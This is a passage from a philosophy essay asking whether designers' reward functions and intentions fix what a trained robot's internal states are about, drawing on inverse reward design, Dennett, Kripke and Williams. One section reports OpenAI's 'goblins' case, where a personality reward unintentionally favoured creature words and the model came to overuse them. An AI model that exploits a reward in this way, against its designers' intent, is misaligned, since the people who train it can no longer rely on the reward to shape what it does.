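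A further result makes it hard to infer content from individual rewards. Many learning algorithms keep an estimate of how good each action is in each situation, and these estimates need initial values. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* compares a learner that receives the potential-based bonus with one that receives no bonus but starts with estimates based on the same potential. Wiewiora proves that the two make the same updates throughout learning and that, for a broad class of policies, their behaviour is indistinguishable.

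Suppose two litter robots are built like this. The first robot's code has a line that rewards driving up to things. The second robot's code has no such line, but its starting estimates favour being near things. If what the code rewards fixed the content of a robot's states, their states could differ in content even though training had changed both robots in exactly the same way. That seems wrong to me. Someone who thinks the written reward fixes content would do better to appeal to the behaviour that the reward makes optimal, which the bonus for driving up to things doesn't change.

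### Working back from the reward to the desire

If a reward can differ from the desire behind it, perhaps we should treat it as a clue to that desire. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) do this in *Inverse Reward Design*. In their example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass. She tests it on ground with grass and dirt paths but no lava, and her reward doesn't penalise lava because she hasn't thought of it. A reward that did penalise lava would have produced the same behaviour in her tests. They conclude that the robot should treat the two rewards as equally likely to express what Alice wants, although she wrote only one of them.

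They write $\tilde r$ for the written reward and $r^*$ for the true one, which would express exactly what the designer wants. $\tilde M$ is the training environment and $\xi$ is a course of behaviour in it. The probability that a designer with the desire $r^*$ writes $\tilde r$ is

$$P(\tilde r \mid r^*, \tilde M) \;\propto\; \exp\Big(\beta\;\mathbb{E}\big[\,r^*(\xi) \mid \xi \text{ comes from training on } \tilde r \text{ in } \tilde M\,\big]\Big).$$

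In other words, designers are more likely to write a reward the better it makes the machine behave in training, judged by what they really want. The number $\beta$ measures how good they are at this. If $\beta$ is 0 they pick a reward at random, and if it is very large they almost always pick the best one. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each desire, given the reward:

$$P(r^* \mid \tilde r, \tilde M) \;\propto\; P(\tilde r \mid r^*, \tilde M)\,P(r^*).$$

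Suppose an inspector finds the weight rule in the litter robot's code and wonders what the engineers wanted. From what she knows of them, she thinks there is a 0.8 probability that they wanted litter gone and a 0.2 probability that they wanted weight collected, perhaps because someone pays them by the kilo. Suppose also that they could choose only between the weight rule and a rule that rewards litter.

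If the practice beach had no pebbles, and no litter too light to count, both rules would have produced the same behaviour. Each desire then gives the weight rule a probability of 0.5, and the inspector's probability that they wanted litter gone is

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.5}{0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.5} = 0.8.$$

She has learned nothing from the code. If the beach was covered in pebbles, however, the weight rule would have filled the bin with stones. Engineers who wanted litter gone would probably have noticed and written the other rule. Let the probability of the weight rule be 0.1 if they wanted litter gone, and 0.9 if they wanted weight. (The formula gives these numbers if, by the standard of each desire, the better rule beats the other by about 2.2 when multiplied by $\beta$.) The probability that they wanted litter gone is now

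$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.1}{0.8 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.9} = \frac{0.08}{0.26} \approx 0.31,$$

and the probability that they wanted weight is about 0.69. The same few lines of code leave the inspector thinking that the engineers wanted litter gone in one case, and that they wanted weight in the other. The difference comes from the beach.

The second answer would be wrong about the engineers in our example. They wrote the weight rule because it was easy, and the formula doesn't account for effort. If engineers who wanted litter gone would settle for the easy rule six times in ten, even on a beach full of pebbles, the probability that they wanted litter gone rises back to $0.48/0.66 \approx 0.73$. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their model of designers' mistakes is simple, and leave systematic mistakes to later work.

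Their simulations do show that such reasoning can be useful. The robots trained on maps of dirt and grass, then had to cross maps where 5% of the ground was lava. A robot that took Alice's reward literally often drove into the lava. A robot that worked out which desires were consistent with her reward, and planned for the worst of them, mostly kept out of it. But a robot that avoids everything its designer didn't consider will also avoid an unexpected pot of gold.

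For a theory of content, it matters that the inference assumes the designer already has the desire. Alice already wants her robot to keep out of lava, in the sense that she would penalise entering it if she thought of it, and the calculation is meant to reveal this. The probabilities describe what an observer should believe about the designer, so a result of 0.31 doesn't mean that the robot's state S is 31% about litter. It also matters that the 0.8 came from outside the code, and that it alone determined the result on the beach without pebbles.

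### Desires that do not fit into a reward

Inverse reward design can find what the designers want only if some reward function expresses it. According to the computer scientist Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis*, one always does, because we can think of any goal or purpose as maximising the expected total of a single number that the agent receives over time.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out when this is true. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, or between gambles over histories. A *Markov* reward is one that depends only on the most recent experience. They prove that a Markov reward can express a goal if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms:

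- **Completeness:** for any two prospects, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- **Independence:** mixing the same third prospect into both options, with the same probability, doesn't change which is better.
- **Continuity:** if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
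- **Temporal $\gamma$-indifference:** putting the same experience in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a discount $\gamma$, which may depend on the experience.

The first four are the standard axioms of expected utility theory, and the last is new. The theorem also covers a designer's goals rather than the learning agent's. In that version, both the preferences and the reward are about what the designer observes, and the agent may observe less.

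This condition is demanding in the beach case. The engineers can see whether an object is litter, but their scale only measures its weight. Even if their preferences satisfy all five axioms, the theorem guarantees that a suitable reward exists for someone who can calculate it from what the engineers see, not that anyone could calculate it from weight alone.

There are also perfectly clear wishes that no Markov reward can express. Abel and colleagues give the example of a machine on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. To see why this is a problem, suppose that the engineers want their robot to rake two patches of sand, both north to south or both east to west, so that the lines match. Let $a_N$ and $a_E$ be the rewards for raking the first patch in each direction, and $b_N$ and $b_E$ the rewards for the second, and ignore discounting. Then

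$$(a_N + b_E) + (a_E + b_N) = (a_N + b_N) + (a_E + b_E).$$

The right-hand side is the sum of the totals for the two matching patterns, and the left-hand side is the sum for the two mismatched ones. If both matching patterns are optimal, each has the highest possible total, $v$. The mismatched totals then also add up to $2v$, and since neither can exceed $v$, each must equal $v$. So the engineers can't choose numbers that make both matching patterns better than both mismatched ones.

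Abel and colleagues prove that such inexpressible tasks exist whether we define a task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of courses of behaviour. They also drew tasks at random in small environments, and in nearly every setting they tried, they found some that no reward could express. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) adds that no such reward can make playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal policy.

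I don't think this limit should worry the engineers much. They could solve the problem by letting the reward depend on the direction in which the robot raked the previous patch. Bowling and colleagues cite later work that deals with a similar counterexample by simply enlarging the state. Another of Abel and colleagues' results is harder to avoid. For some tasks, each of several environments has a suitable reward, but no single reward suits them all. A reward that fits the practice beach perfectly may be wrong for the next beach, and the engineers might have no reward that fits both.

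Completeness causes a different problem. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, argue that anyone who writes down a Markov reward forces their goal to satisfy the axioms, whether or not it did before. Suppose the engineers want the robot to remove litter and leave nesting terns in peace, but have no view about how much litter would justify disturbing a bird. They still have to choose a number, so they write minus 5 for each disturbed tern. The reward now makes it worth disturbing a tern to collect six cans, but not four. So it leaves out part of what the engineers want, because it doesn't distinguish litter from pebbles, and also contains a preference they don't have.

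### Rewarding goblins

A reward can also miss a desire that seems easy to satisfy. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how ChatGPT began to mention goblins and gremlins unusually often. After GPT-5.1 launched, its use of "goblin" rose by 175% and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. The problem grew with later models, and OpenAI traced much of it to an optional "Nerdy" personality that was meant to be enthusiastic and playful. Nerdy answers made up only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per response as the rest.

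During training, OpenAI had scored answers with a reward meant to encourage the personality. Its staff compared answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same problems that contained neither word. In 76.2% of the datasets they audited, the reward tended to be higher for answers with those words, which nobody at the company had meant to encourage.

The 76.2% measures how widespread the bias was, not how strong, so by itself it doesn't show that the reward caused the habit. But the company also tracked mentions of goblins during training, and found that as they rose under the Nerdy instructions, they rose by nearly the same proportion without those instructions. It thinks the habit spread partly because later training data included some of the model's own answers. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, but it had started training before the company found the cause, and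 it mentioned goblins even more than its predecessor.

Each pebble in the robot's bin is a failure by the engineers' standards, but a goblin in a single answer may be the kind of playfulness that OpenAI wanted. The company itself says that one could be charming. Its staff disliked how many there were, and a reward that scores one answer at a time doesn't measure how many other answers contain the same joke.

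OpenAI responded by removing the reward and filtering creature words out of its training data. This supports part of the argument for tracing content back past the rule to the people who wrote it, since these designers checked the results and changed the rule. But they could say what was wrong only after seeing a lot of goblins. Wanting playful answers may not have determined how many goblins would be too many.

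### Choosing between the reward and the desire

Designers can write different reward functions to serve the same desire, or the same function to serve different desires. So anyone who uses "what the reward is for" to explain what a machine's states are about has to choose whether that means the code or the desire behind it.

Someone who thinks the reward fixes what a state is about could start from the individual rewards. The state that sends the bird down a corridor would then be mostly about where the bird hasn't been lately, because most of its reward came from going to such places. Perhaps that is acceptable. But the same approach could give different contents to the states of Wiewiora's two learners, even though training changed them in the same way. The natural remedy is to consider only which policies the reward makes optimal, since bonuses based on a potential don't change that.

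This remedy causes a problem on the beach without pebbles. There, the weight rule and the litter rule make the same policies optimal, so optimal behaviour in training can't determine whether S is about weight or litter. If the robot later picks up driftwood on another beach, there is no answer to whether S was wrong. We can't appeal to the code's mention of grams, because the remedy was to stop relying on what the code mentions. If we included the new beach when working out which policies are optimal, the weight rule would count the driftwood as a success. But we would need a reason to apply the rule to a beach where nobody used it for training.

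If the engineers' desire fixes what S is about, the driftwood was a mistake, because they wanted litter gone. But suppose a second team has a sponsor who pays by the kilo for whatever comes off the beach. If that team writes the same weight rule, trains on the same beach without pebbles and happens to use the same random numbers, its robot will be identical to the first. Each team's desire explains why it wrote its rule. So if desires fix content, the first robot's S is about litter and the second robot's S is about weight, although no examination of the robots, the code or the training records could reveal the difference.

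Nobody finds it strange that words can differ in this way. The letters *g-i-f-t* mean a present in English and poison in German, and a reader can't tell which by examining the ink. But ink has only derived content, and the same may be true of S.

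## Is content that comes from designers only borrowed?

In *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, Searle says that words have content because minds do. Philosophers call having content "intentionality." A thirsty woman is in a state that is about drinking, however anyone else interprets it, and Searle calls this intrinsic intentionality. The French sentence *j'ai soif* is about thirst only because French speakers use it that way, so its intentionality is derived. A gardener may also call his lawn thirsty, but the lawn is dry and has no states about anything. Searle calls this "as if" intentionality, which is a figure of speech and not a kind of content.

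The proposal about the litter robot likens state S to the French sentence. A critic could say S is more like the lawn, because French speakers use their sentence to say something and nobody uses S to say anything. A similar dispute has arisen over chatbots. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* holds that a chatbot's sentences get a meaning from its designers' purposes. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) denies that these sentences have any meaning, even an inherited one. It argues that passing on a word's meaning requires at least an implicit intention to refer to something or communicate something, and that language models can't have such an intention.

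Philosophers who agree that machines have only derived content may disagree about what non-derived content requires. John Haugeland preferred to call it "original", which implies only that it doesn't come from someone else's content. It could still depend on the creature's surroundings or past. In his late work he argued that a thinker must be committed to getting things right, maintain the ways of understanding them that it shares with others, and be ready to revise those ways when they fail. The litter robot does none of this. But these conditions don't mention neurons, so something without a brain could in principle meet them.

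Jerry Fodor agreed with Searle that simple artifacts have only derived intentionality. Dennett opens *Evolution, error, and intentionality* (1990) with a conversation in which he offered a vending machine that accepts a dud coin as an easy case of misrepresentation, and Fodor instantly called it irrelevant for that reason. Yet Fodor's theory bases content on causal relations between symbols and the things they stand for, and he thought that a robot with the right causal links to the world might have content of its own. The litter robot has a camera and a gripper, so Fodor would have to ask whether these give it the right causal links.

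### The coin detector in Panama

Dennett thought the vending machine was relevant. His machine sells soft drinks in the United States and contains a device for recognising quarters, which he calls a "two-bitser". When someone puts in a quarter, the device goes into a physical state, Q, and the machine accepts the coin. Roughly, Q means that there is a genuine US quarter in the slot. Certain worthless metal discs also put the device into Q by mistake, and it occasionally rejects a good quarter.

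If the discs became common, the owners would pay for a better detector. Cleverer forgers might then make better discs, and eventually another improvement would cost more than the stolen drinks. The owners therefore put up with a detector that some discs can fool. But its metal and wiring don't determine whether it is a quarter detector that some discs fool or a quarter-or-disc detector that works correctly. Dennett answers that the shared intentions of the people who design, build, own and use the device determine which it is.

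Now someone moves the device to a drinks machine in Panama. The Panamanian quarter-balboa has the same weight, thickness, diameter and composition as a US quarter, and only the stamping differs. The device still goes into Q under the same conditions, but different cases now count as mistakes.

| Q comes on at | In the United States | In Panama |
|---|---|---|
| a US quarter | right | wrong |
| a quarter-balboa | wrong | right |
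| a worthless disc | wrong | wrong |

Success semantics can explain the table rather well without assuming that the machine has desires of its own. Q causes the machine to hand over a drink, and the owner wants to be paid in money that he can spend locally. The content of Q is then the condition under which handing over the drink gets the owner what he wants.

But the owner in Panama did not design the device. Its American designers wanted to detect quarters, and may never have heard of a balboa. The formula for the robot refers to the people who wrote the reward, so the matching formula for the coin detector would make Q wrong whenever a Panamanian customer paid with a good coin. Dennett allows that we can go on describing the device by its original purpose, and it may still have "Model A Two-bitser" stamped on its side. But the new owner has no reason to care about that purpose. The account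 that uses the example of Roman concrete avoids this problem by letting an AI system's function come from those who deploy or use it as well as from those who design it. A defender of the formula could make the same change, but then the robot's state S might stop being about litter when the engineers sold the robot to a museum that collects shells.

Anderson's *Machine Intentionality, the Moral Status of Machines, and the Composition Problem* (2012) tells a longer story of this kind about Robby, a robot that can talk. Robby spends years mining a medicinal compound, C1, on a distant planet. When the market for C1 collapses, his owner, John, moves him to another planet, where conditions happen to make his C1 detector respond to an industrial solvent, C2. Robby announces that there are 4 kilograms of C1 less than a metre down, when there are 40 pounds of C2 at least 50 feet down. John fits a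 cheap translation module between Robby's language centre and his voice, and another behind his microphones. Everyone now hears Robby talk about C2, while Robby "hears" himself talk about C1. John says he has repaired a fault in the way Robby's words connect to the world.

In the companion case, a kidnapper takes his neighbour Sally to an alien planet, where her senses go wrong so systematically that she thinks she is at home growing flowers when she is mining C2. The kidnapper fits her with two translation devices of the same sort. It would be nonsense for him to say that he had repaired her, or that her beliefs were now about C2. She has false beliefs about flowers, and his plans for her don't change that.

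Anderson concludes that only something with moral status, such as a creature that can suffer, can have beliefs with a definite content. That conclusion may be hasty, because Sally's years of growing flowers could be enough for her beliefs to stay about flowers, in which case Robby's years of mining C1 should do something similar for him. But the two cases do give us a good sign of borrowed content. If a new owner can change what a machine's state is about by having a new use for the machine, the content was never the machine's own.

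### A fault is a fault relative to something

Saul Kripke argued that it is no easier to say when a machine is broken than when it has been fooled, even though a mechanic can find a bent spring without asking what anybody wants. He published the argument only as a long footnote in his 1982 book on Wittgenstein, but *Kripke on Functionalism* (Burgess 2016) explains it from the transcript of a lecture Kripke gave in 1984.

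Kripke's target was the idea that a mind is something like a program that the brain runs. Consider a calculator that we would all say multiplies. Let $N$ be a number so large that nobody will ever enter it, and define "nultiplication" as

$$x \otimes y = \begin{cases} xy & \text{if } x < N \text{ and } y < N \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Every answer the calculator ever gives is consistent with its nultiplying. We could say that it multiplies because it would give the true product of any two numbers, however large, if it never broke down or ran out of memory, but this assumes that we know what counts as breaking down. If the device is for nultiplying, then 0 is the correct answer for enormous numbers, and the true product would be a sign of a fault.

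Kripke concludes that "this object is malfunctioning" does not describe a physical property of the object. As Burgess puts it, the phrase is short for "this object is malfunctioning, considered as an implementation of program $y$". Once we have chosen a program, we can use physics to check whether the object departs from it, but physics doesn't determine which program to choose. We overlook this with calculators because their designers had a program in mind. If a calculator had fallen from the sky, which program to judge it by would be an open question.

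Several readers objected to the argument in Feser's blog post *kripke contra computationalism* (2012) on the grounds that an engineer could tell what a calculator does by examining its circuits. But as another reader pointed out, circuits don't literally add or multiply either. An eight-bit adding circuit can only hold numbers up to 255, and a simple one starts again from 0 after that, so 200 plus 100 comes out as 44. We describe this as addition that has run out of room, but we could also describe the same wiring as performing a different operation flawlessly.

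*Kripke on functionalism and automata* disputes this argument, maintaining that the usual definition of computing a function, as philosophers apply it to physical objects, escapes the problem without becoming circular. Even if that is right, something like Kripke's point holds for the litter robot. Suppose it picks up a pebble when no part has failed and its network is exactly as training left it. It is working perfectly as a copy of the trained network, but it has made a mistake as a collector of litter. If an electrical fault then altered the network so that the robot ignored pebbles, it would collect litter better despite being a defective copy. The engineers would welcome this change because of what they wanted the robot for.

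The proposal differs from Kripke's case, though, because his designers had a particular program in mind and knew which step each part was supposed to carry out. The engineers on the beach had in mind only what the robot should do. Their purposes can make the pebble a mistake by the robot without obviously making it a mistake by S.

### Causing a content and constituting it

Feser considers whether God might have settled which program our brains run, as a programmer does for a computer. He objects that the meanings of our thoughts would then be in God and not in us, just as the meaning of a sentence is in its users and not in its ink. This follows if our having those thoughts *consists in* God's having certain intentions. But if God merely made creatures with eyes and memories, who went on to have thoughts about the tide, those thoughts would still be their own, even though they would owe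 their existence to God.

Content can be "derived" in two senses. In the causal sense, a state's content is derived if someone else caused the state to have it. In the constitutive sense, it is derived if having that content consists partly in facts about someone else's mind. A father who teaches his daughter to recognise cormorants has caused her to have beliefs about cormorants. He may have done it only to keep her quiet on a long walk, and he may since have forgotten the bird's name, but when she sees one on a rock, she still believes that it is a cormorant. Most of what anyone believes is derived from parents and teachers in the causal sense, and nobody concludes that it is borrowed.

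Baker (2009), in *The Metaphysics of Malfunction*, gives clear examples of dependence that is more than causal. Marks on paper, noises and leg movements could exist in a world without any beings that have beliefs, desires or intentions, but signatures, promises and dance steps could not. These examples don't all involve *other* people's minds, since a dancer's own intentions may be what makes her movement a dance step. Content is borrowed only if it consists partly in facts about somebody else's mind.

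Arguments about machines often shift from the causal sense to the constitutive one. *Machine Intentions* (Berkich, 2018) describes a sceptic who reasons that a robot's design completely determines its purpose and function, so its actions can only be an extension of the roboticist's actions. The sceptic's argument is about agency, but people reason about content in the same way. Even a very detailed design doesn't settle whether a thing's states now get their content from the designer's mind. The sceptic's premise about design is also doubtful for a machine that learns, since no engineer specified S.

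To find out which sense applies, we can imagine changing what is in the other person's mind and nothing else. If the father had given exactly the same lessons because he hoped to sell his daughter's drawings of cormorants, she would have had the same beliefs. If English speakers had used "eggs" for onions, the same ink on the shopping list would have been about onions. For the robot, we have to imagine that the engineers wanted something else when they wrote the reward, and that the robot turned out the same.

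### Clean beaches and ballast

The team with the sponsor who paid by weight came close to this. Suppose one team wants clean beaches and the other wants ballast for small boats, for which any heavy object will do. As before, the two teams write the same code, run the same training and get identical robots. On its first day at work, each robot comes across a 60-gram pebble, S comes on, and the robot puts the pebble in the bin.

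If the designers' desires constitute the content of S, the first robot was wrong to take the pebble for litter, and the second was right to take it for ballast. A courier might mix up the crates, so that each team receives the other's robot. If content depends on the desire of the people who wrote the reward, each S keeps its old content. If it depends on the desire of the people who use the robot, as it seemed to in Panama, the two contents are swapped when the crates arrive. Neither robot's behavior changes in either case.

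So the designers' desires supply derived content in the constitutive sense, if they supply any. The obvious objection is that such a difference in content explains nothing the robots do. In Dretske's well-known comparison, a soprano's high notes shatter a glass. The notes are words with a meaning, but the glass would have shattered even if they had meant something else or nothing. *It Is What You Think* recounts that Fodor called the fear that all content might be like this "epiphobia". The paper argues that the fear is mistaken, but Dretske and Dennett both took it seriously.

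The standard reply comes from externalism, the view that what people think often depends on things outside their heads. Hilary Putnam imagined a planet called Twin Earth, whose rivers hold a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemistry. A woman on Earth and her double there may be alike in every way that affects how they move, but her thoughts are about water and her double's are about the other liquid. If we accept this, we can't reject a difference in content merely because it doesn't affect how anyone moves.

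But the women on Earth and Twin Earth have seen and drunk different things. The two robots have met exactly the same things, and the only difference is what some engineers had in mind. A closer precedent is Tyler Burge's case of a man who believes he has arthritis in his thigh. His belief is false because doctors use "arthritis" only for a disease of the joints. Burge asks us to imagine that the man's body and experiences had been the same but people around him had used the word more broadly. He would then have had a different belief, which might have been true. In this case, the content of one person's belief depends on what other people mean by a word.

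This is the best support an externalist can offer the proposal, but it is weaker than it looks. Burge's patient uses a public word and means by it whatever the experts mean, so when a doctor tells him that arthritis affects only joints, he accepts that he was wrong. The robot doesn't defer to its makers in this way. If an engineer showed it slides about litter, it would keep gripping pebbles until somebody retrained it.

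Externalists can also say that we seldom want to explain bare movements. The woman on Earth fetched water and her double fetched something else, and the contents of their beliefs explain why. But the content of S gives only an empty explanation of why one robot was collecting litter and the other ballast. If the first robot counts as collecting litter because its makers want litter gone, and S is about litter for the same reason, then explaining the collecting by the content of S just means citing the makers' desire twice.

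A defender might look to the past instead, since the engineers' desire was supposed to explain why S causes gripping in the first place. The two teams spoil this answer as well. Let $K$ be the fact that S is linked to the gripper, let $R$ be the written reward together with the practice beach and the random numbers, and let $D$ be the team's desire. Then

$$P(K \mid R, D) = P(K \mid R).$$

Once we know the reward and the training conditions, we learn nothing more about how the robot turned out by knowing what the team wanted. The team's desire explains the link only by explaining the rule, and here two different desires led to the same rule. What the robots share is enough to explain everything they do.

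The teams' desires do make a difference later. When the first team finds its bin full of pebbles, it will probably retrain its robot, while the second team will ask for more of the same. Two identical scrawls can differ in a similar way if one is a signature and the other a doodle, because a bank will pay out on only one of them. That difference is real, but it explains what the bank does rather than anything the ink does. Calling the pebble a mistake likewise helps to explain what the engineers do, whereas we usually ascribe beliefs to something to explain its own behavior.

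### Could a borrowed content be a belief?

In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (Keshet, 2026), Keshet compares a thermometer that reads 22 °C with a woman who sees something in a yard and thinks there is a dog there. He argues that she is mistaken if there is no dog, but that a thermometer showing the wrong temperature is malfunctioning rather than mistaken, because the reading means nothing to it. He thinks large language models are like the thermometer in this respect, and concludes that they can't be morally responsible for what they write.

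Keshet supports the comparison by describing how the models work. A model computes a probability for each possible next piece of text, and a sampling procedure picks one. The training objective rewards accurate prediction and includes no term for truth or meaning. The model relates pieces of text only to each other, so it has no access to what they stand for. Models that also take in images or sound do better, but he cites studies in which they rely too heavily on text and report things that aren't there.

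Some of this is less damaging than Keshet supposes. Evolution's "objective" doesn't include truth or meaning either, yet evolution produced people who have beliefs. The bird in the grid experiment ate far more worms when its reward was mostly for novelty, so a learning process can produce states that are good for something its objective barely rewards. Keshet also describes training as predicting human-written text, without sampling. That leaves out reinforcement learning, which works on the model's own answers and encouraged ChatGPT's goblins. And a litter robot deals with physical objects rather than just symbols, since it sees cans, drives up to them and closes its gripper on them.

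Keshet uses the thermometer to make two points. He defines derived content by its source, as content that comes from outside interpreters, but he also says that intrinsic content is meaningful *for the subject*. Some content may meet neither description. Much of what goes on in human vision seems to be about edges and distances without meaning anything to the person, and nobody's intentions assigned it that content. So if S means nothing to the robot, it doesn't follow that its content is borrowed. Making the robot conscious wouldn't help much either, if Krzanowski (2025) is right in *Consciousness, normativity, and intrinsic meaning in large language models* that consciousness alone isn't enough to give a system meanings of its own.

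In *Dynamic Derived Intentionality in Large Language Models*, Tortoreto (2026) grants that a language model's content is far more flexible than that of words on a page, since the model produces new sentences to fit new contexts. He also thinks the model resembles a person with implicit beliefs, whose states are likewise spread out, learned from statistics and hard to inspect. The difference, for him, is that other people can hold the person answerable for what she believes. He regards training on human feedback as adjusting a model to norms that lie outside it, and he allows that a machine with a different architecture might one day be answerable itself.

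This fits the litter robot well. The pebble was a mistake by the engineers' standard, and the robot has no part in that standard beyond being switched off and retrained. But answerability is a demanding condition on belief in general. A dog that digs in the wrong corner of the garden seems to believe that its bone is there, though we can't ask it to defend the belief. The dog has its own use for what it is looking for, which the robot may lack. The dog wants the bone and will be disappointed, and its digging fails by a standard that doesn't depend on what its owner wants from it.

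*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) rejects the distinction between original and derived content for brains and machines alike. On its account, a system has intentionality over a domain if it contains a finite structure, $F$, that generates correct and independent outputs across that domain. It does not matter whether $F$ is in silicon or living tissue, or how it got there. On this view, trained language models already qualify, because competent questioners judge their answers correct and $F$ can be identified from those answers.

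On this account, a machine's content need not be second-rate just because somebody built the machine, and the two robots have the same standing because they contain the same $F$. But the account depends on the word "correct", and what counts as correct for the robots is in dispute. A questioner who wants litter would mark the pebble as an error, and one who wants ballast would mark it as a success. Kripke's question about the calculator therefore arises again, except that the questioner now decides what counts as an error, as the designer did before. Dennett, who thinks that human content is derived too, would accept this result.

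People who want to give the robots some content of their own could start from what the robots have in common. On Nanay's theory, S would be about where a thing is and how to grip it, whatever the makers wanted, and neither robot would have been wrong about the pebble. But Nanay doesn't count such states as beliefs.

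## Can intentions give content to internal states that no engineer wrote?

The engineers wrote a reward function and chose a learning algorithm, but nobody wrote S, which formed in the network while the algorithm ran. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) says that neural networks "aren't built; they're grown." The people who train a network usually can't interpret it afterwards either. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) uses "prediction opacity" to mean our ignorance of which real-world patterns a trained network encodes.

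Ordinary machines are different. A clockmaker fits a pendulum because she believes that it will keep a steady beat, and that a steady beat will help the clock tell the time. She intends the pendulum to keep the beat, so that is what it is for. The engineers on the beach have no such beliefs about S.

The philosopher C. Hurshman drew a conclusion from this in *Do opaque algorithms have functions?* (2024). As *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* reports the argument, the components of opaque neural networks have no functions that derive from intentions, because engineers lack the necessary beliefs about how the components work. In steps:

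1. A part gets a function from people's intentions only if those people have suitable beliefs about the part.
2. Engineers who train an opaque network have no such beliefs about its parts.
3. So the parts get no functions from the engineers' intentions.

The proposal about the engineers' desire needs some link between that desire, which is about a beach, and a state inside a robot, and function is an obvious candidate. If Hurshman is right, S must get its function from something other than the engineers' desire, such as its training, or have no function.

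Step 2 may not stay true. Mechanistic interpretability studies what goes on inside trained networks, and according to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) it aims to describe the function of their components. Some researchers pick a component and ask what it does, while others start from a concept, such as litter, and look for a matching component. An engineer could find S either way and form beliefs about it. But then, on Hurshman's argument, S could have a function only once the engineer had formed those beliefs, although it had already been closing the gripper in the same way for weeks. Someone who wants intentions to settle what S is for would do better to reject step 1.

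### From the robot's job to a part's job

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* rejects it. The programme of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology's annual meeting, ESPP (2026), lists the philosopher Iwan Williams as the author. He calls the functions he has in mind *deployment functions*, and defines them in two steps:

- **The system:** an AI system has the deployment function of doing $G$ if people design, deploy or use it to do $G$.
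- **The part:** a component of that system has the deployment function of doing $F$ if it contributes to the system's doing $G$ by doing $F$.

If a company deploys a chatbot to answer factual questions, then answering them is the chatbot's function, even if it was trained only to predict the next piece of text. The function of any component is then whatever it does to help answer those questions. Only the first step involves anyone's intentions, and those intentions are about the whole system. Williams models the second step on the minerals in Roman concrete, which helped it resist seawater even though no Roman had any beliefs about them.

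The engineers use the litter robot to clear litter. If its internal state S helps the robot do this by carrying information about litter, then S has the function of carrying that information, and it represents litter. If a pebble sets S off, S misrepresents the pebble as litter.

But S carries information about more than one thing. Suppose the robot comes across 100 objects on a beach, and S turns on for exactly those that weigh 10 grams or more.

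| | 10 g or more, S on | under 10 g, S off |
|---|---|---|
| litter | 36 | 4 |
| not litter | 9 | 51 |

Then

$$\begin{aligned}
P(\text{litter} \mid S \text{ on}) &= 36/45 = 0.8 & P(\text{litter} \mid S \text{ off}) &= 4/55 \approx 0.07 \\
P(\text{heavy} \mid S \text{ on}) &= 1 & P(\text{heavy} \mid S \text{ off}) &= 0
\end{aligned}$$

S is a fairly reliable sign of litter and a perfectly reliable sign of weight. The concrete example seems to favour the view that S represents weight. Saying that the minerals contribute by forming plates describes how they work, and S works by responding to heavy things. If that is its function, S represented the pebble correctly.

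Williams (2025) suggests a better answer in an earlier paper, *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* He discusses internal states whose pattern matches a pattern in the world, as the links between certain cells in a rat's brain match the layout of places the rat knows. He warns that such a match may be a by-product. The states may also match something else, which may explain the system's behaviour more directly.

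We can ask the same thing about S. If heavy objects on the beach stopped being mostly litter, S would not help the robot clear litter, however well it tracked weight. If S tracked litter by colour instead, it could help just as much as before. So its link with litter explains the robot's success more directly, and its link with weight explains only how it tracks litter. But this assumes that success means clearing litter. If success meant earning reward, the link with weight would be the more direct explanation. The result therefore depends heavily on the intentions in the first step, because they determine which success we are trying to explain.

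### Normativity, misrepresentation and explanation

Williams sets three tests for any account of the functions that are supposed to give AI systems content. The functions must be normative, meaning that a part can fail to do what it should. They must allow for misrepresentation. And they must be relevant to what people are trying to explain when they say that part of a network represents something.

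Deployment functions are normative, unlike the weaker kind of function that Robert Cummins described in 1975. Griffiths (1993), in *Functional Analysis and Proper Functions*, explains that a *Cummins function* is a part's contribution to some capacity of a larger system, and that any capacity will do. The human body has a capacity to die of various diseases, for example, so an organ's contribution to such a death is one of its Cummins functions. Dirt stuck in a pipe can have the Cummins function of a one-way valve. Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, gives the example of clouds, which function as rain producers in the water cycle although they have no purpose.

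Deployment functions are also contributions to a capacity, but only to a capacity that people want the system to have. Because the robot is supposed to clear litter, Williams counts a part as malfunctioning if it doesn't make its characteristic contribution. A state that misrepresents fails in the same way.

It is less clear that the norm applies to the part. Millikan points out that a defective can opener is still for opening cans, even if it has never been able to open one. On Williams's definition a part has a function if it contributes, and a part that has never worked has never contributed. The word "characteristic" lets him count S's response to a single pebble as an error, because S usually does its job. But suppose the engineers ship the robot to a shore that has driftwood and no litter. S comes on all day and the bin fills with wood. The engineers would say that S keeps misrepresenting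 wood as litter. Williams can agree if S keeps the function it had on the practice beach, but then its past matters after all. Otherwise he could say that the robot is failing at its job without saying anything about S, which may be enough for the engineers but gives S no content.

Williams thinks functions based on training history also pass the tests of normativity and misrepresentation, so he argues for preferring deployment functions on explanatory grounds. Researchers attribute representations to parts of a network to predict its failures, correct its bad behaviour and build models that serve us better. They are interested in the tasks we use the model for now, which may differ from what training fitted its parts to do.

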